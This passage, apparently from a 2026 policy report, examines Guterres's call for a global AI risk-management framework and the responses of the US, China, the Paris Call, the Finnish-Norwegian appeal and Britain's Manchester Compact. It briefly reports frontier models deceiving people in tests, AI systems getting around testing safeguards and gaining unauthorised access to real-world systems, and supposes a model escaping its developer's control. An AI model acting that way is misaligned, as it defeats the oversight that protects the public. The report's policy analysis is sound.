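| General Assembly, 22 September | Powerful technology without accountability | Responsible pacing, a risk management framework | Governments, especially those with the most advanced AI | None reported | Moyo |
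| Bridgetown, 23 November | Power passing from states to companies | The framework, with independent oversight | All member states | One year | The Express Tribune |
| Security Council, 24 November | AI in war, falsehoods, an uncontrolled race | The framework, talks on autonomous weapons | Governments, especially those with the most advanced AI | None reported | Xinhua |

Guterres asked for common testing in nearly all of these speeches. In the Security Council he repeated the Geneva wording on baselines and verification, along with a passage about how aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust. Speechwriters reuse text, and repetition is better evidence of a settled policy than of growing alarm. In September he began to talk about the pace of development and gave the testing proposals a name, and in November the date changed.

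### Why he became more urgent

AFP's wording suggests that Guterres spoke up because he was leaving. He could also have been responding to developers' warnings and the year's AI incidents, or he could have spoken about AI more because the UN calendar happened to put several AI events in his last year.

Scheduled events explain much of how often Guterres spoke about AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, in September 2025, he launched the Dialogue as "the world's principal venue" for collective attention to AI. *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* records that he welcomed the Panel to its first meeting in March 2026. He then appeared with its co-chairs on 1 July and opened the Dialogue on 6 July. Any Secretary-General would have spoken on those occasions. But the schedule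 doesn't explain Bridgetown, a special summit he chose to co-host, or the new content in September, since he addresses the Assembly every September.

The developers' warnings seem to explain that change best. Guterres's departure was as certain in July as in September, but he did not discuss pauses or pacing in his July speeches in Geneva and Shanghai. By mid-September he was discussing them, and he cited the people building AI as his reason. The Scientific Panel may also have contributed, because it released a brief on AI safety and loss of human control before the Assembly debate. But its experts had already warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to Johnson, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the Geneva meeting that tests had shown frontier models deceiving people. Guterres heard all this in July and still did not raise the question of slowing down. The developers'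 warnings also helped him make his case, because it is hard to dismiss the chief executive of an AI company as opposed to innovation.

There is less evidence that incidents changed his position. In Bridgetown he cited recent outages and cyberattacks, and systems behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate", but he identified no particular case in the remarks that allAfrica published. These examples support his general argument but don't show that any one event changed his mind.

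Guterres most plausibly set the one-year limit because his term was ending. No UN meeting on AI is due in November 2027, and a deadline tied to the second Global Dialogue in May that year would have been easier to defend. With five weeks left, he could not lead a negotiation, but he could leave his successor a date that governments and journalists would remember. However, he had also set a deadline for autonomous weapons in 2023, when he had more than three years left to serve. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) describes his whole decade in office as an effort to make the UN a forum for governing new technologies, which also counts against a late change in his position.

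None of this proves a motive. Speeches are good evidence of Guterres's priorities and wording, but not of whether he influenced anyone. Many more leaders raise AI at the Assembly than in 2017, but the technology has changed so much since then that they would probably have done so without him. The advisory body is better evidence of his influence, because governments adopted two of its proposals in a negotiated text. A draft resolution that kept the one-year date would be similar evidence that the Bridgetown request had influence.

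## How the United States responded

By 5 December 2026, twelve days after Guterres's Bridgetown call, the United States had made no widely reported reply. US officials had already rejected global governance of AI many times, most prominently at the UN in September. But in the same months, President Donald Trump's administration offered China a channel for reporting AI incidents and sought access to American companies' best models before release.

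### No known reply to the Bridgetown call

In its account of the close of the Bridgetown summit, Xinhua quoted only Guterres and Mottley, and mentioned no American reaction.

The United States could also have replied the next day, when Guterres repeated his request in the Security Council, where it has a permanent seat. He told members they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, according to Global Issues' *Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (2026). That page and Xinhua's report cover his speech but not those of national delegations, so an American delegate may well have answered him there.

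The US administration has made no known reply. No draft resolution yet requires governments to take a position, so its silence is neither consent nor refusal. The administration may be waiting for a text, or it may think it has already answered.

### What American officials said before Bridgetown

The administration opposed the UN's new AI bodies before either had met. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the Security Council on 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue. He said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The administration argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. CSIS's *What the UN Global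 Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* called the launch a milestone but cited the speech as a sign that support was incomplete. A more sympathetic account, the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, described his tone as "respectful but firm" and his message as a refusal to let the UN dictate American policy.

In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's 40 members. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, the Associated Press reported. The American delegate objected that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Since Washington opposed a panel that only assesses research, it seems very unlikely to support a framework with independent oversight.

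Later that month Kratsios led a large delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi. On 20 February he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

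The delegation, which included Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt, also promoted sales of American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offered this technology to allies as a route to "real AI sovereignty", by which it meant that a country adopts American systems and sets its own rules for them.

On 25 June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership. He said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. He proposed that countries pursue "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, instead of trying to build every layer of the technology at home. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher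 Landau made the sharpest attack on the UN that day. He wanted to dispel "the myth of AI global governance", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), and was referring to both the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body that China launched the following month.

Helberg left more room for cooperation at an Atlantic Council event the same month. He was sceptical of global frameworks, but saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, and said the administration was talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain national security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). The administration therefore objects mainly to who would be in charge, and less to cooperation on AI safety itself.

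On 22 September, Guterres asked for a multilateral risk management framework. Later that day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). This is the closest thing on record to an American answer to the framework, but Xinhua does not report that Trump mentioned Guterres's proposal by name, and the proposal had no known deadline at that point.

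Kratsios spoke to the Security Council the next day, at a meeting where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for safeguards. He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He added that the United States wanted allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology". The Russian state outlet RT, citing the news agency RIA Novosti, reported that Washington was committed to diplomacy and dialogue but said dialogue must not turn into global control.

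Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the administration and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI development to accelerate without government ground rules. That was probably true among the leaders speaking at the UN that week. But Landau said in June that more than 20 countries supported the AI Opportunity initiative. It matters a good deal whether those countries merely like American investment or would also vote against a UN framework.

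### Trump's change of tone in November

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). This was a real change, because he would have no reason to accept limits to prevent a danger he considered imaginary.

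The change did not extend to regulation. On 19 November, four days before Guterres spoke in Bridgetown, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The two remarks are consistent if "guardrails" means limits that Washington chooses and can lift at will. In September, Trump had already named the Department of Justice as his preferred guardrail. On this reading, he became somewhat more willing to accept that AI is dangerous, but hardly more willing to give other countries a say in the response. Neither remark, as reported, mentions the UN framework, so they are weak evidence of how his government would treat a draft.

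### Talks with China

The administration's dealings with China in September are harder to reconcile with its speeches. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York during the week of the General Assembly, and China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

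Such a mechanism would work roughly like a hotline. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could warn Beijing that the attack was not deliberate, and Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, who reports it and how quickly. They would also have to believe each other, which would be difficult because a government could claim that an attack it ordered was an accident.

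Guterres had asked for something similar on 22 September, when he drew the comparison to Cold War channels. There is no sign that Bessent took the idea from him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for a global alert system that week, but as the last of several steps. He wanted governments to begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then find ways to verify each other's commitments.

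Bessent's proposal is narrower than either of these because it involves only two governments and covers only incidents that affect national security. Roytburg does not report that China accepted it. The proposal would not give a third country the right to a warning, even if the same incident took that country's hospitals offline.

On the day the commerce ministry announced the dialogue, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Chinese President Xi Jinping stood next to him at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump therefore overstated their agreement, at least in public. Roytburg sees this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match. A more modest explanation is that Trump objects to rules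 written by international bodies but sees a direct arrangement with Beijing as an ordinary security deal, which he could make without accepting anyone's authority over American companies.

### Government access to models before release

At home, the administration has regulated AI more than its language suggests. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal affairs site Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing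 System*, 2026).

Companies that agree to early access have a reason to cooperate, since the same government can take their products off the market. Calling the arrangement "voluntary" therefore overstates how free they are to refuse. The arrangement may also demand more of developers than anything Guterres requested, because his list would not give anyone the power to delay a release.

Like his framework, the American arrangement has someone other than the developer examine a frontier model before the public can use it. That similarity is important, but the two differ in almost everything else. The American examiner is a government with a stake in its own companies' success. Other countries have no right to the results, so a Caribbean health ministry, for example, would have to ask the company whether a model had passed. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release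 Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

### The American case against a UN framework

Trump's main argument is that AI's benefits are too large to put at risk. He told the Assembly that he would not stifle the growth of something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The argument is a serious one, because delay can also harm people. If a model would have helped researchers find a treatment a year earlier, holding it back means that patients die that year whom the treatment could have saved. A framework may also lock in a poor idea of what is dangerous. Capabilities change within months, so tests that 193 governments negotiated over a year could be out of date by the time they are adopted, and companies would still have to pay for them.

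Those costs would fall unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for extensive testing and verification. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies can meet such requirements most easily, while a small developer might spend much of its budget on compliance. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, warned the Council that concentrating control of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

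The second argument is that under a common framework, the United States could follow the rules and lose its AI lead to China, which might only claim to follow them. Trump said "We're leading now over China by a lot" and that he intended to keep it that way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). An American company that promised to run a safety test and skipped it would risk a leak, a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation. Outsiders have fewer ways of finding out whether a Chinese company had skipped one. Guterres made a similar point in September when he said that unverifiable pauses would not work.

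If the UN regulates AI badly, American voters can replace only their own government, not those of the other 192 member states. The UN also has little technical capacity of its own, and its negotiations are slow. In November, after 13 years of discussion on autonomous weapons, governments agreed to start developing international rules without deciding whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). A Justice Department prosecutor, by contrast, can demand documents and bring charges within months. However, the United States contributed to the slow pace of the weapons talks by proposing a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, which weakens the example as support for Washington's position.

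### The reply to the American case

Supporters of the framework can say that Trump is attacking something the UN has not proposed. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the proposal as neither a treaty nor a regulation, and the General Assembly could not force the United States to follow it. These points rebut the charge of a "globalist scheme", but they do not entirely remove the American worry. Guterres did ask for transparency "requirements" and independent oversight, and a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice once foreign regulators and large customers demand it.

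That possibility is also a reason for Washington to take part. If other governments agree on a test and write it into their purchasing rules, American companies that sell abroad will have to pass it whether or not American diplomats helped design it. Refusing to negotiate would let China and others do more of the drafting.

On innovation, some of the companies that would bear the costs want common rules. Amodei asked governments to "establish common standards" for testing, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for international standards and fast incident reporting. Altman also rejected the idea that competition leaves his company no choice, saying it had slowed down on its own before and would again. Their support warrants some skepticism, because both companies released new models within a week of first calling for a slower pace, as ABC News pointed out, and rules that burden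 smaller rivals would help them.

The administration's own conduct does more to weaken the innovation argument. In June it kept two of the country's most advanced models off the market for 19 days, which is hard to defend if every delay is an unacceptable loss. It evidently agrees that some models need checking before release, so the remaining disagreement is about who should check them.

The argument about China can also support international checks. If the danger is that Chinese companies will cheat, the United States needs a way to catch them, and neither the Department of Justice nor an American testing programme can inspect a laboratory in Shanghai. Some form of mutual verification could allow such inspections, though the United States would have to let outsiders examine American models in return. A government that refuses all such checks has to rely on staying ahead, which would not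 protect it from an accident with a weaker model or from criminals who use one.

National control also works much better for the United States than for countries like Barbados that have no frontier AI developer. The US government can call in a developer's executives or block an export. Countries without a developer can still suffer the effects of a system that a foreign company built and a foreign government examined in secret, whatever laws they pass.

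The strongest of the American arguments is that the UN is poorly suited to this work. It has no experienced testers, and a body answerable to 193 governments would struggle to protect commercial secrets or keep up with new models. These are good reasons to give the technical work to national institutes, but not for governments to go without a common method.

### What Washington might accept in another forum

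Incident reporting is the most promising element, since Washington has already proposed a version of it. The channel with China could begin with serious security incidents and later expand to include near misses or more countries. Guterres wanted countries to learn from each other's failures, but the channel would probably stay confidential, so while it had only two members, only the United States and China would learn from it.

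The United States and its allies could plausibly adopt common tests for AI models. Helberg's interest in coordinating on national security threats could extend to testing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The US government could share its methods, and perhaps its results, without giving foreigners access to the models. It would have to trust its partners with the details, because an attacker could also use a precise account of how to get dangerous help from a model. The United States might also accept the agreement Amodei proposed against using AI for biological weapons, since it would place little burden on legitimate businesses and would apply to China too.

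Washington might well support poorer countries' access to AI through exports and private investment. It would be less likely to support the global fund that Guterres wants, because other governments would help decide how to spend the money. The administration keeps its own testing arrangements secret, so it also seems unlikely to support public transparency, although it might require companies to disclose more to the government.

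Independent oversight is by far the least likely element. Every American statement since September 2025 has ruled out an international body with authority over AI policy, and Trump tolerated guardrails in November only on a condition about China that an outside overseer could not guarantee. At most, Washington might let several allied governments test the same model and compare results.

No existing forum suits all of these elements. Pax Silica brings together countries that Washington trusts, which leaves out China. The bilateral talks include only the United States and China. The G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, is the best compromise, and Britain plans to make the control of AI central to its 2027 presidency, according to ABC News. But most UN member states do not belong to the G20, so even an agreement there would fall short of the "globally inclusive" framework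 Guterres asked for.

Governments could still bring such agreements back to the UN. A short General Assembly resolution could welcome common testing and incident reporting but leave the work to national institutes, which would give American diplomats much less to oppose. They might let it pass by consensus and state their reservations afterwards. If the text created a UN overseer, they would almost certainly call for a vote.

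## How China and other governments responded

If the United States forced a vote on a framework in the General Assembly, other governments could probably win. In February, 117 of them approved the members of the Scientific Panel over American opposition. But a panel that only assesses research is much easier to accept than independent oversight of AI companies. As of 5 December, no government had been widely reported to back Guterres's one-year deadline, and there was no known draft resolution to put it into effect.

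Many governments want the UN to have a role in AI but have not taken a position on the Bridgetown call, and several are pursuing their own initiatives. Barbados comes closest to endorsing the call, since Mottley co-hosted the summit, although she herself demanded liability and a kill switch. Macron used his message to Bridgetown to promote his Paris Call. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, praised the summit for heeding an appeal that her own president had launched with Norway's prime minister.

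### China

China has backed UN governance of AI for years, and much of Guterres's list was already Chinese policy when he drew it up. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks within the UN on an international institution for AI and proposed a testing system based on levels of risk. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese draft resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In an action plan of July 2025, China also backed the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the sharing of information about AI security threats.

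None of this is a reply to the Bridgetown call, and Beijing has made no widely reported reply. The Chinese experts the UN expected in Bridgetown do not necessarily speak for their government. At the White House in September, two months before the call, Xi said that China and the United States must keep AI "always under human control", without specifying who would check. The British prime minister and the leaders behind the Finnish-Norwegian appeal have said almost the same thing, so agreement on the principle does not indicate whether Beijing would let a foreign tester into a Chinese laboratory.

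China probably would not let outsiders inspect its AI models. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative stresses national sovereignty, and neither that document nor its 2025 action plan offers such access. Domestically, China has since August 2023 required companies that offer generative AI to the public to carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator if their services could influence public opinion. But the assessment also covers political content, and the state runs the system. Like the US government, the Chinese government also wants the companies it examines to beat their foreign competitors.

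The agreements China has joined fit this reading. In February 2025 it was one of 58 signatories of a Paris AI summit declaration that called for a "global dialogue" on AI governance and warned against market concentration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). In early September 2026 it accepted US-promoted G20 guidelines that favour "flexible" governance over strict rules, according to *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), from the newsletter A Moveable Feed. Neither text, as described, would let third parties examine anyone's models. China did not join the Paris Call, which asks developers to support such examinations. But the Paris Call also builds on work by the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China, so Beijing may have objected to the G7 connection as much as to the content.

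The UN suits China better than these smaller groups. China has a seat there by right, many partners among developing countries and little reason to fear inspections, which the General Assembly has no power to order. China gives up little by offering its support, but that support could still be useful to Guterres's successor. A text on common terminology, testing methods and help for poorer countries would be much more credible with one of the two leading AI powers behind it.

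The United States would have another reason to oppose a Chinese-sponsored draft if it repeated the 2023 initiative's objection to unilateral measures that disrupt AI supply chains. That objection is evidently aimed at American controls on chip exports. China could also pursue its ideas through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July. The organization could offer training and technology to poorer countries without waiting for 193 governments to agree.

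### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, released their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. Guterres asked the General Assembly for a risk management framework the next day. The appeal is short. It points to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission, and then makes a request to each of three audiences:

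- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

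The third request goes beyond anything Guterres asked for in Bridgetown and is closer to the agency he favoured in 2023. It also suggests what should trigger stronger safeguards, a question he left open. Under the Finnish-Norwegian idea, if tests showed that a new model could shut down a power grid without human help, governments would meet, and the developer would not decide alone what to do next. The appeal does not define the thresholds or what the meeting could decide, and the word "explore" leaves each signatory free to conclude that an institution is a bad idea.

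The meaning of "mandatory" is also unclear. A company can adopt a protocol and later drop it. Testing becomes mandatory when a government requires it by law, and the appeal does not commit its signatories to passing such a law.

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed the appeal at launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later, which is plausible because the appeal remains open to new endorsements. The list is more varied than the appeal's Nordic origin would suggest, and includes Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

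None of the Security Council's permanent members was among the signatories. Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Von der Leyen's signature is valuable because the European Union already has a law on general-purpose AI models that applies to foreign companies selling there, but she did not sign on behalf of each of the 27 member countries.

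### Macron's Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on France's own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Counts of the Paris declaration's supporters vary because governments kept joining. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society or research groups. The Dutch government's version of 10 November, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. By 23 November, Macron was claiming the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

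Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). His participation is consistent with Washington's willingness to discuss specific dangers outside the UN.

The text closely matches the Bridgetown request. Signatories commit to "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", supported by common standards and methods. They single out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A health ministry with no testers of its own could then look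 up a model and compare its results with those of competing models.

The Paris Call also touches on both of Mottley's demands. Governments recognise that their laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when the harm crosses a border. That could eventually help Barbados if a foreign lab's agent hacked one of its banks. Developers promise to keep mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The company would hold this switch, but Mottley wanted the customer to have one.

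Several of the declaration's promises are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company that already gives one institute some access could reasonably claim to comply. Signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about incidents, but commit only to exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and it sets no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc reported. Two developers could therefore get the same alarming result from the same test and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its commitments. CeSIA's criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the Bridgetown request.

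The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it. The word was probably a late addition, since the Canadian page also lists fewer governments. It creates no duty by itself, but it is important because governments have so far offered few details on verification.

Macron proposed in Bridgetown that market access should depend on a developer's joining, but the declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November does not include this condition. The closest passage mentions "clear incentives" for safety without naming any. France could not easily impose the condition alone, because EU countries share a single market and many of its product rules. The EU as a whole could make it costly for a developer to refuse, but the United States would probably treat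 the condition as a trade barrier.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's position has changed considerably since February 2025, when it and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement and presented the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

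The plan got its name, the Manchester Compact, on 30 November, a week after Bridgetown. Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

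The compact is still a proposal with no signatories. Its four subjects are only broad headings, so it can't be compared exactly with Guterres's framework. Two of them, independent checks and incident reporting, closely match items on his list. A common testing method is not among the four, but independent checks would be hard to compare without one. Help for poorer countries might be covered under beneficial use, or it might be left out.

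Burnham also has to decide how many governments he needs. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. That is right if the aim is to govern frontier AI, since most of its developers are in those two countries. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text. If A Moveable Feed is right about September's guidelines, Britain would be asking governments to accept independent checks a year after they endorsed light rules.

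The alternative is to go ahead without the reluctant governments. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. A coalition would be much easier to assemble, but it might add little to the Paris Call, which Britain has already signed.

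Britain's AI Security Institute has experience testing frontier models, so British diplomats can base proposals on their own government's work. However, Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham may therefore have to ask other governments to accept checks that British law does not yet require. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) mentions plans for cybersecurity reviews and legislation.

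The three initiatives overlap most on testing and incidents, and differ most on the role of the UN:

| | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Named 30 November 2026, for the 2027 G20 |
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Six governments and ten companies in the Canadian list; 18 leaders by Macron's later count | None yet |
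| Testing | Mandatory before release | Common methods, published results | Independent checks |
| Transparency | Transparent company safety protocols | Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Disclosure of risks |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious incidents | Information sharing and early warning | Disclosure of incidents |
| Oversight | Independent evaluators, perhaps an international institution | National authorities and third-party evaluators | Independent checkers, not yet named |
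| Poorer countries | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation | More accessible methods and results | Possibly under "beneficial use" |
| Role of the UN | Member states explore a new institution | No new role | Works through the G20 |
| Source | President of the Republic of Finland | Government.nl, Prime Minister of Canada | Prime Minister's Office |

### The wider membership

By Gill's count, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, equal to about 70% of the UN's membership. He counted three in 2017, one of whom may have been Guterres himself.

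Gill's count does not measure support for a framework. A leader who spends one sentence on job losses counts as much as one who wants international inspections. The concerns can also conflict, since governments that worry about falling behind may want faster access to AI, while others want its developers to slow down. The Finnish-Norwegian call, published the same week, is a stricter test of support because leaders had to endorse specific requests. About 20 countries had done so at its launch, roughly one for every seven leaders in Gill's count. Some of the others may not have been invited, so their absence does not prove that they would refuse.

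Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa have all backed the UN in general. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, they joined China and the other members of the BRICS group in calling for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. They also stressed digital sovereignty, the idea that each country should control technology and data within its borders. This idea fits a voluntary framework with national testing much better than an international overseer.

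India's record shows why general support is hard to interpret. India co-hosted the 2025 Paris summit, signed its declaration and hosted the next summit in New Delhi. But neither India nor Brazil was among the first signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call or on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. This does not mean they rejected either text, since both remain open and Macron's later total includes leaders who are not on the Dutch list. Still, a framework without India would leave out the world's most populous country.

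Russia is likely to resist independent oversight. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, its delegate opposed supranational bodies to oversee the technology. Russia did not vote against the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026, which suggests that it will tolerate UN research but not necessarily UN supervision. When Guterres repeated his request for a framework on 24 November in the Council, neither Russia nor any other member was widely reported to have endorsed it.

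African and Caribbean governments have more to gain from the framework than most, since they have few ways to test foreign models themselves. Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, Sierra Leone joined the Paris Call, and the African Union Commission signed the 2025 declaration. These separate decisions do not amount to a joint African position on the Bridgetown call.

Such a position would matter a great deal if it existed, because Africa has 54 votes in the General Assembly and the Caribbean Community, a regional group that includes Barbados, has 14. Together they would supply 68 of the 97 votes needed for a simple majority if every member state voted. They could insist that help for poorer countries remain part of the text, although they could not make a frontier developer open its models.

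### Whether these initiatives would help a UN framework

The initiatives could supply much of the technical content of a UN text. The Paris Call's signatories want to build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which national testing bodies already cooperate. The General Assembly could recommend any method those bodies agree on and publish. The Manchester Compact could supply wording on incidents and human oversight that the largest economies had already accepted.

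The Finnish-Norwegian call has the most direct route into the UN because it is partly addressed to member states. Finland or Norway could submit a draft resolution and invite the other signatories to co-sponsor it. Spain, one of those signatories, led the 2025 negotiations on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue with Costa Rica, so the group has recent experience finding wording that most governments can accept.

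But governments have limited time and attention. The same officials may have to follow Paris, the G20 and the UN, and small countries often have only a few diplomats in New York to cover everything. Overlapping membership makes this worse. Five of the first six governments to sign the Paris Call had already signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, so adding up the signatories of both overstates how many countries are doing the work.

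Timing may be a bigger problem. Recent G20 leaders' summits have taken place between September and December. If Britain's follows that pattern, governments might finish the Manchester Compact around the time Guterres's year ends on 23 November 2027. A delegation that disliked the UN framework could argue for waiting for the G20, and many sincere supporters of the framework might agree. Britain could avoid this by circulating drafts before the second Global Dialogue in May, when the co-chairs will seek common understandings among all governments.

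Another risk is that the smaller groups finish first and present the UN with a text that most of its members did not help write. Mottley made this complaint about AI rules in general. Poorer countries might accept a testing method from Paris or London as a useful tool but reject it as a condition of doing business, especially if Macron's market-access idea spreads. They would have much more reason to accept it if the sponsors let them propose changes and paid for the capacity to run the tests.

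## The contest to succeed Guterres and the candidates' views on AI

As of 8 December 2026, the Security Council had not chosen a successor to Guterres. It had held ten straw polls since July, and diplomats expected an eleventh on 11 December, according to Brunnstrom (2026), *Security Council plans 11th poll*. The office may be vacant on 1 January.

The four leading candidates all have some connection to AI or digital technology through their own work or their governments' policies. Most of their known records predate the Bridgetown call, so they indicate what each candidate might do with it but are not evidence of a commitment to it.

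### The rules and the tenth straw poll

One or more governments must nominate each candidate. The candidate then submits a vision statement, a CV and details of campaign funding, and takes questions from governments in a webcast dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The rest of the contest takes place in private.

In a straw poll, each of the Security Council's 15 members marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". These non-binding polls let the Council find out who could win before it votes formally on a resolution, which needs nine votes in favour and no veto. The General Assembly, which makes the appointment, has never rejected the Council's choice, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

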